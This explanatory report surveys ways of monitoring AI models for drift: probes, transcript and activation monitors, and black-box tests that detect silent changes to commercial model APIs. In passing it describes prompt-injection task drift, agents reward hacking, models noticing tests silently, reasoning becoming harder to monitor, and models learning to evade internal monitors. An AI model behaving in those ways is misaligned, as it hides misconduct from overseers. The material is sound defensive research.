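Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a day, and the share that contain a bad act rises from 1% to 1.5%. A monitor has to check every conversation to stop the bad acts, but an accurate transcript monitor can detect the rise by checking about 7,700 random conversations from each period, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Each sample is less than 1% of a day's traffic, so how little compute probes use matters much less for detecting drift of this size than for catching each act.

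Probes become more attractive when bad acts are rare. If the share of conversations containing a bad act rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, even a monitor that makes no mistakes needs about 235,000 conversations from each period to detect the rise. A probe that catches 90% of bad acts and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations needs about 20 million, because the share it flags rises only from 1.009% to 1.018%. The probe can process that many in 20 days. But if its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.01%, perhaps because more users began to ask about network security, the share it flags would rise by about the same amount even if the model had not changed.

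Having a transcript monitor read only the conversations that the probe flags solves most of this problem. Of the roughly 10,000 conversations flagged each day, about 90 contain a bad act before the change and 180 after it. If the monitor judged these conversations accurately, it could reveal the difference within a day. It still couldn't detect a rise in the kinds of bad act that the probe misses.

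### What the original computation adds

Some questions are about the model as well as the text. If a user hints at the answer they want and the assistant gives it, the transcript contains the hint and the answer, but not what the assistant would have answered without the hint. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* used this problem to measure how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced the actual answer.

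The researchers gave four open models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether each poster was in the wrong. They ran each question twice, once with the user hinting at an answer and once without the hint. The monitor had access only to the run with the hint and had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. The models answered with a single token and no reasoning.

Each monitor was a small LoRA adapter that switched on only after the conversation had ended. With the adapter on, the model answered a question about its earlier reply, using the activations stored from the conversation. To check that such a monitor could read activations, the researchers added or subtracted a random vector inside the model. The monitors learned to identify whether the vector had been added or subtracted, although nothing in the text revealed this.

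They then trained other monitors on altered replays of the same conversations. One version reworded the user's text. Another kept the text but packed the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added an instruction saying the conversation was a replay. All the monitors predicted what had happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROC.

| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
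|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reworded conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Output probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own answer, with no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

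The original computation beat the best altered replay by between 0.004 and 0.014. For the smaller Gemma model, the gain could have been chance.

The 0.014 gap does not measure the value of activations over a transcript, because the altered replays also ran through the monitored model and those monitors read its activations too. None of the monitors in the table was a separate model that had only the text. The small gap means that investigators who rely on replays lose little when the formatting is wrong. An exact replay may lose nothing. On Qwen3 14B, monitors did almost equally well whether they learned from exact replays or from live activations, although the researchers had kept the software, batch size and numerical precision the same.

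The output probabilities also did well. For this test, the researchers used only the difference

ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer).

If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 55% and the other answer 45%, the difference in log probability is −0.2, and the hint may well have changed the model's answer. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the difference is −4.6, and the model would probably have given that answer anyway. A customer who receives output probabilities can calculate this difference without internal access. The calculation works for a choice between two answers, but there is no equally simple number for an hour of an agent's work.

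The original computation helped more in unstable cases. For about one example in seven, rewording the anecdote changed the answer that the model gave without a hint. Every method did worse on these examples. The AUROC of the output probabilities was up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The monitor with the original computation was still the best for all four models, often by a wider margin than on the stable examples. An investigator studying why a model made a particular decision may therefore gain more from the original activations than the average gain across all examples. A drift monitor gains less, because it averages over many decisions and most of them are stable.

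The study cites others that did compare activations with text alone, with mixed results. Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) found that on tests of factual recall, text-only methods could do as well as methods that translate activations into words. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer and found that activations gave no advantage. By contrast, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models could explain their own activations better than other models could. Ashuach and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Much of the accuracy remained when the activations came from only a description of the nouns and names in the question.

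Karvonen and colleagues' result matters most here because their task closely resembles the one with hints. It suggests that a good reader of the text can often predict a model's behaviour about as well as a monitor inside the model can. Factual recall is a weaker test, since another language model may recall the same facts.

### Hijacked tasks

*Task drift* happens when an assistant stops doing what its user asked and follows instructions that it found along the way. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page that contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Get My Drift?*, detected such cases from a difference in activations:

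Δ = h(instruction and outside text) − h(instruction alone).

Using only Δ, a linear classifier separated clean texts from texts with planted instructions almost perfectly. It also worked on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

This method takes its reference reading from the same conversation, which adjusts for what the user asked. Lu and colleagues' readings along the assistant axis aren't adjusted this way, which is one reason they change with the topic. But planted instructions are part of the text, so a transcript monitor can look for them too. Near-perfect detection from activations therefore doesn't show that a monitor needs activations.

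It is harder to tell whether a planted instruction changed what the model did. The study of original computations tested this on two models. An agent had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and a planted note claimed that a human reviewer had already approved it. The monitor had to predict whether an agent that accepted the change would have rejected it without the note. Monitors given the original computation again did slightly better on average than those given altered replays. For the smaller Gemma model, however, predictions from the output probabilities were better on average than the activation monitor's. That difference could be due to chance, and the activation monitor had only about 2,600 training examples, fewer than half as many as any other monitor in the study.

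### A black-box monitor for coding sessions

Over a long coding session, an agent may stop following an instruction such as "always verify before claiming success". *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a free, text-only monitor for such lapses.

Compass relies on 60 short sentences called anchors. Some describe good practice, such as loading a website to check that an update worked. Others describe mistakes, such as writing a secret key into the code. An outside encoder turns the anchors and each new prompt from the user into embeddings, and the score is

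(average similarity to the three closest good anchors) − (average similarity to the three closest bad anchors).

If the two averages are 0.47 and 0.52, the score is −0.05. Compass raises an alarm when the score falls below −0.032 or when the prompt is very close to any bad anchor.

Wang tested Compass on 100 invented prompts, half good and half bad. With general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" as anchors, the AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting the maxims as concrete sentences that resembled real prompts raised it to 0.79, and a better encoder raised it to 0.84. Adding ten bad anchors based on prompts that Compass had misjudged raised it to 0.92, but Wang acknowledges that this figure is too high because those prompts were still in the test. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, but Wang's description of that test does not yet include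 results.

More basically, Compass scores the user's prompts, not the agent's replies. If the agent stops checking its work while the user keeps making the same kinds of request, the score stays the same. Compass therefore detects data drift, and it can detect persona drift only when the user's messages reflect it. Other black-box monitors avoid this limitation because they can also use the agent's replies. Ding and colleagues, for instance, measured persona drift by questioning copies of a session.

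Compass takes little computation to run. Scoring a prompt took 0.16 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor, and the whole system, which also searches the user's saved notes, took 1.8 seconds. Wang estimates that about 80% of the false alarms in real sessions came from automatic messages that the coding software inserted among the user's prompts. A filter removed those messages.

Compass also inserts its alarms into the agent's context. In an experiment with six commercial models, the alarms made the models significantly better at resisting fabrication but had no significant overall effect on three other behaviours. An operator measuring drift should record when these alarms appear, because they can change the agent's behaviour.

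### Reports from companies that run probes

Google's public versions of Gemini include probes for detecting cyberattacks. But in Google's tests, when another model disguised the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 21%.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes a bolder case for activations. Goodfire sells tools for reading models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task by cheating, such as by stealing the answer key. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents and counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. It subtracted averages, as researchers do for trait directions, to find a direction in the activations that accompanied the cheating. It reports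 that its probes caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning missed.

This suggests that a probe can be a useful addition to a transcript monitor. To show that probes are better, Goodfire would also have to count the cases that the transcript monitors caught and the probes missed, at the same false-alarm rate. Any monitor's alarms are also more likely to be correct when cheating is frequent. The probe in the earlier example raised about 111 false alarms for every bad conversation it caught, but if half of all attempts involved cheating, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

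Goodfire calls monitoring with a second language model "slow and prohibitively expensive", and mentions that Anthropic recently had 481 million transcripts to investigate. Whether reading them all would be prohibitively expensive depends on their length. At 2,000 tokens each and an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a small language model could read them for about $96,000. At 100,000 tokens each, which is plausible for agents, it would cost about $4.8 million.

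Goodfire also proposes using its probes during training to pause runs in which a model cheats and to fix the tasks that encourage cheating. A model trained against an internal monitor may learn to evade it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors now use methods for translating activations into text, but that these methods aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

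*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into text. One copy of the monitored model learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and another learns to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

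The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the text can be wrong. Producing it also takes far more computation than running a simple probe. If the copy writes 100 tokens about each activation vector, describing one vector for every token of a conversation takes roughly 100 times as much computation as the conversation did. The method may be practical for examining a few suspicious moments in an investigation, but hardly for every conversation.

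### Reasoning that models don't write down

Transcript monitors work well today partly because models write out much of their reasoning, and several organisations expect this to change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

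Tests also suggest that newer models are harder to monitor. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

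None of this shows that probes can replace transcripts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. An agent's actions also remain visible when its reasoning doesn't. If it deletes a file, the log records the deletion whatever the model wrote beforehand. Losing sight of the reasoning matters most when the same action can be honest or dishonest, such as reporting that a test passed.

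When an agent's reasoning becomes less readable, its behavior can appear to improve because the transcript monitor misses more. Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions contain a bad act, and the monitor catches 80% of them. An update then makes the reasoning less informative, and the monitor catches only 50%. The share of sessions with an alarm falls from 0.8% to 0.5%, although the agent behaves as badly as before. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, an operator has to keep measuring the monitor's miss rate, for instance by staging bad acts and counting how many it catches.

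### Recalibration after a model update

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of one model. After an update, the operator has to run the labelled training prompts through the new model, record the activations, retrain the probe and choose a new threshold. The operator can reuse the labels, so most of the extra work is computation. Google's researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data, which is practical because the probes are small.

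A jump in the average score on the day of an update doesn't show that the model has drifted, because the new scores aren't on the same scale as the old ones. Keeping the old probe doesn't solve this, because it may fail on the updated model, just as an old trait direction may fail after fine-tuning. The operator can compare rates of confirmed bad acts before and after the update, or run both versions of the model on the same prompts, as researchers do when they compare training checkpoints.

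A transcript monitor doesn't need retraining when the model it monitors changes, as long as the new model's transcripts resemble the old ones. But many transcript monitors are themselves commercial models that their providers update. An operator can check for changes in the monitor by running it on the same saved transcripts every month and comparing the results.

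## Commercial models followed from outside

Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its answers, but outside observation has become much more precise since 2023. Early studies asked a model hundreds of questions and scored the answers. One of the most sensitive current tests sends a one-letter prompt and reads the probabilities of a single token. Such tests are good at detecting changes in a service, but they reveal little about what changed or whether it matters.

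### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same eight tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of them. On the eighth, a set of visual puzzles, its score rose by about two points.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones, correct | 84% | 51% |
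| A counting puzzle about digits, correct | 84% | 35% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion survey, questions answered | 98% | 22% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches, correct | 1% | 38% |
| Code that ran and passed its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| US medical exam, correct | 87% | 82% |

To check how much of this could be chance, Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. The March version changed its answers on 2.8% of questions and the June version on 7.0%, while the two versions differed from each other on 27%. Comparing individual answers also revealed more than comparing averages. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only four points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

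The coding score fell mostly because the format changed. The June version put its code inside the quotation marks that chat windows require, and these stopped the code from running. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper had not checked whether the code itself was right. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's score was 52% for March and 70% for June, whereas the original measure had shown a fall of 42 points.

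The first version of the paper also tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither could do the task. In the revised paper, half the numbers were composite, and the March version still scored 84%.

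The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose composites at random. About 95% of composites in their range have a factor below 30, and many of these, such as 16,450, are easy to recognize as composite. But GPT-4's approach to the problem did change. Although the prompt asked it to reason step by step, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

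Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and argue that the paper showed a change only in behaviour. The distinction matters to anyone asking whether GPT-4 had become less able, but it matters less to a customer whose software ran the code directly and stopped working in June. A drift monitor for that customer should count the quotation marks as a failure.

OpenAI had given the two versions different dates, so the study measured the effects of a known update. It couldn't show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

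### One model name in August and October 2025

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large change in the behaviour of a model offered under the same name. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name in OpenAI's API (the interface through which software sends prompts to a model) that OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. Another language model played a user sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery or agreeing with a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

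In the mid-August results, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o hardly changed on the same scenarios between the two dates, so the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

Measurements from only two dates can't show whether the model changed once or fluctuated. Kaplan also notes that neither this study nor earlier ones like it state the smallest change they could have detected. The omission hardly matters for a reversal this large, but it would matter a great deal if a study found no change.

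Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where most people use the model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports an average gap of 6.5 points between API and website scores over 45 comparisons. Adding an approximate copy of the website's hidden instructions to the API prompts reduced the gap only to 6.4 points.

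A monitor on the API can miss drift that ordinary users experience. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that, over three months, the default version of xAI's Grok on the social network X went from strongly endorsing a pseudo-scientific claim to almost never endorsing it. Through the API, Grok's endorsement score stayed at about 75.

### Model equality testing

All these studies score answers for particular qualities, so they would miss a change in anything else. A more general approach tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with reference answers, which can come from a local copy of an open model or from the same service at an earlier date.

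Their statistic is MMD, the comparison of similarities within and between samples that also serves to detect data drift. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, they define similarity as

k(y, y′) = the number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token.

"The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match in three positions out of four, if each word is one token.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with ten answers to each, giving 250 answers on each side of the comparison, and set a 5% false-alarm rate. They tested *quantised* models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to make them cheaper to run, and models with a hidden statistical watermark in their word choices. The median power to detect these changes was 77%. The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from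 Wikipedia. It detected replacement by a different model every time, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. For one Llama model, the answers from Perplexity's version differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

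### The rank-based uniformity test

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requires only one answer from the service to each of 100 prompts. But it also requires a local copy of the genuine model, which generates 100 answers to each prompt.

The local copy also scores how surprising each answer is. A token has rank 1 if the local copy gives it the highest probability of coming next, rank 2 if it has the second highest, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the service's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local answers, with no ties, its percentile r is 0.30.

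When the service runs the genuine model, each percentile is equally likely. The test sorts the percentiles from n prompts and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²,

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest. With 100 prompts, the smallest percentile should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015, and so on up to 0.995. A large ω² means that the percentiles don't follow this pattern.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider that sends part of its traffic to a cheaper model. They averaged the test's power over every share of traffic from 0% to 100%. A test that caught every substitution above 40% of traffic and none below would score 0.6, while a useless test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

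For 4-bit versions of three models, the scores were 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD with the same number of queries. For 8-bit versions, they were only 0.05 to 0.13, so a customer would rarely detect the switch to an 8-bit version. The test scored about 0.9 when the provider secretly added instructions that switch off a model's safeguards. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass, and it had more power than MMD to detect complete replacement of the model.

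The two tests gave different results for one live service, Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model. MMD raised an alarm in every trial, and the rank-based test did so in 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position and ruined MMD's position-by-position comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's alarm rate fell to 21%.

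### Tracking output probabilities

A model's probabilities carry more information than the token it happens to choose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, depending on the provider. They repeat this ten times in each period, and average the log probability of each token. Their statistic is

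S = the average, over all tokens, of |old average − new average|.

For example, if three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 and now have −0.6, −1.4 and −2.3, S is the average size of the changes, (0.1 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 0.1. Randomly splitting the pooled readings and recomputing S shows how large it could be by chance. The method needs partial access to the service and a record of its earlier probabilities, but no local copy of the model.

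The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. Their test had an AUROC of 0.915, while model equality testing had 0.670 and a set of 100 algebra questions had 0.878. One query an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two methods on the same schedule.

The test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one conversation. LoRA was much harder to detect, because one LoRA step moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less. Both kinds of training used a very low learning rate, so a provider's ordinary fine-tuning should change the model more. The benchmark didn't include quantised models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an auditor with a reference copy of the model can reliably detect even quantisation from log probabilities.

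Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded 1.0. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all were in open models, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

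### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the model's text output. The test uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the response have almost the same probability.

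At a sampling temperature τ, a token whose internal score is Δ above its rival's has a probability of

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)).

Suppose an update raises the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which takes a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a customer who used to see both tokens now almost always sees the same one.

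The monitor finds prompts with nearly tied next tokens by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different answers. A model at temperature 0 should always choose the same token, but rounding and small variations between runs break near-ties in different ways. The monitor collects 50 reference answers to each of five chosen prompts, then sends each prompt three times per check. Even if nothing has changed, an evenly tied prompt gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, but all five prompts give repeated tokens in the same check only 0.1% of the time.

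On a set of altered models similar to the earlier set, the AUROC was 0.90 overall and 0.87 after one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. At the same cost, model equality testing reached an AUROC of only 0.61, even at temperature 0.

The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

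The detection rates in the next table use different measures and different altered models, so they don't give a strict ranking.

| Test | Access | Queries to the service per check | Quantised | Fine-tuned | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text; a local copy or earlier answers | 250 | 77% median power, including watermarks | Over 50% power after one pass | 100% power; about 75% within the Llama family |
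| Rank-based uniformity test | Text; a local copy with its probabilities | 100 | Average power 0.39–0.64 at 4 bits, 0.05–0.13 at 8 bits | Detected within one pass | More power than MMD |
| Probability tracking | Probabilities of one token; earlier readings | 10 | Not tested | Detects one step of full fine-tuning | Not tested |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at temperature 0; earlier answers | 15 | Not tested | AUROC 0.87 after one step | One confirmed live case |

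### Variation in a service that hasn't changed

All these tests need a reference, and a commercial service rarely stays unchanged long enough to provide a clean one. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. The number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, or about seven in 30, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different.

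These figures overstate how much the answers vary in meaning, because a single changed word counts as a new answer. The Llama result is also surprising, because Nicholson ran that model locally, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, which should have removed the usual sources of variation. Still, one changed answer isn't evidence of drift, as the differences Kaplan found between servers also show.

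Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied variation in how OpenAI serves its models. OpenAI's older API labels each answer with a code identifying the serving configuration that produced it. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, using the same settings and account. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. Even for the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, the most common code accounted for only 19% of answers.

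The answers may have changed less often than the codes, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers and some new configurations may have no visible effect. One of the six model names, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, returned 129 codes. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked its probabilities from June to December 2025 and found no lasting change. The periods don't overlap, but a steady rotation among similar servers could explain both results, because it would affect the old and new samples equally.

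Rotation can still cause false alarms if a monitor collects its whole reference sample in a few minutes. That sample may come mostly from one configuration and the next sample from another, and the difference would look like drift. Collecting the reference sample over several days reduces the problem, as does waiting to see whether a change lasts. The near-tie monitor checked for this by requiring at least four days on each side of a change.

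Performance can also go up and down. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart, with identical settings. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 87% at low reasoning effort and from 89% to 97% at high effort. Someone who tested low effort on only two of those dates could have reported a large improvement, a large decline or little change, depending on the dates.

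That study's audit avoids the problem by sending both requests in each pair at the same time, so the state of the service affects them equally. This works for comparing two settings, or a reseller with the original provider, but not for comparing today's model with last month's unless the provider keeps last month's available.

Even reference answers collected on the same day as the test can vary by chance, so that variation needs to be measured. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, using new reference answers from the official services. The researchers did not compare an official service with itself in the same way, so they couldn't tell how often a verdict would flip when nothing had changed.

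### From an alarm to its cause

Probability tracking can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. One alarm, on a model served by the provider Chutes, went off because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The cause was probably a harmless change in how the service converts text to tokens. The alarm on Together's Mistral model went off because the model had been completely replaced, which only the public changelog established.

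The size of the MMD distance only partly indicates whether a change matters. Gao and colleagues found that MMD distances between endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences on a coding test. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart in MMD but had similar accuracy, often because both were wrong in different ways.

An alarm is therefore most useful for deciding when to run a slower test of the behaviour the customer cares about. A company that uses a model for medical advice could track one token every hour and run its full set of medical questions only after an alarm. Running benchmarks every day is expensive. One public project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

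A test that finds no change is also hard to interpret. Random testing can take tens of thousands of prompts to find a difference that affects one answer in 10,000. Tests that use short prompts such as "x" don't need that many when a change in weights slightly shifts the probabilities on unrelated prompts, as fine-tuning usually does. But they could miss a new safety filter that acts only on questions about weapons, because it might not affect the response to "x".

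A change may also affect only some users. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that lasted for weeks in 2025 and at their peak degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor that sends only a few queries could easily miss such a fault. A dishonest provider could also hide a change by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model.

### Arrangements between black-box and white-box access

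Providers could make outside monitoring much easier without opening their models. The easiest step is to publish a few output probabilities. Some already return only the top five, which was enough for probability tracking. But providers can also restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks there more expensive.

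*Version pinning* means giving each version a dated name and keeping it available, so that customers can run the old and new versions on the same prompts at the same time. Undated names make even careful work hard to repeat. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of how models handle drug resistance in cancer, used undated names, and its researchers can no longer find out which versions answered. Even with pinning, customers must take the provider's word that a dated name always refers to the same version, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that dated names also rotated through many configurations.

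*Attestation* gives auditors a signed record to rely on instead of the provider's word. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of a processor, which signs each answer together with a code calculated from the weights and serving software. An auditor can check that the code matches the system that passed an earlier audit, without seeing the weights. Any change to the covered files changes the code, even if it rarely affects the model's answers. But like a checksum, the code doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

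Attestation requires suitable hardware, a trusted setup and the provider's cooperation. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer require less trust in hardware but are slow. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit meant to take less computation while keeping the weights hidden, but it assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. *DiFR* (2025) compares a service's outputs with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, which removes most of the random variation between honest answers.

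An evaluator may need to look inside a model to learn whether a change is dangerous. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to weights, activations and gradients lets evaluators attack a model more effectively, explain its behaviour better and test what fine-tuning could bring out. They also proposed ways to protect trade secrets, such as having auditors work on the company's premises. For drift monitoring, evaluators would need this access repeatedly, or at least whenever an outside test raises an alarm.

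Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, but the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, to evaluate it. Neither article entitles customers to output probabilities, activations or notice of every update.

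Ristea and Mavroudis report that California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, requires companies to disclose any "substantial modification". Whether that covers quantisation or a new hidden instruction depends on how regulators read "substantial". They also note that an audit is informative only while the deployed system is the one that passed. If auditors can't tell whether the system has changed, they have to repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule or rely on a result that may be out of date. A test that costs a few dollars a year could help them decide when to repeat the audit.
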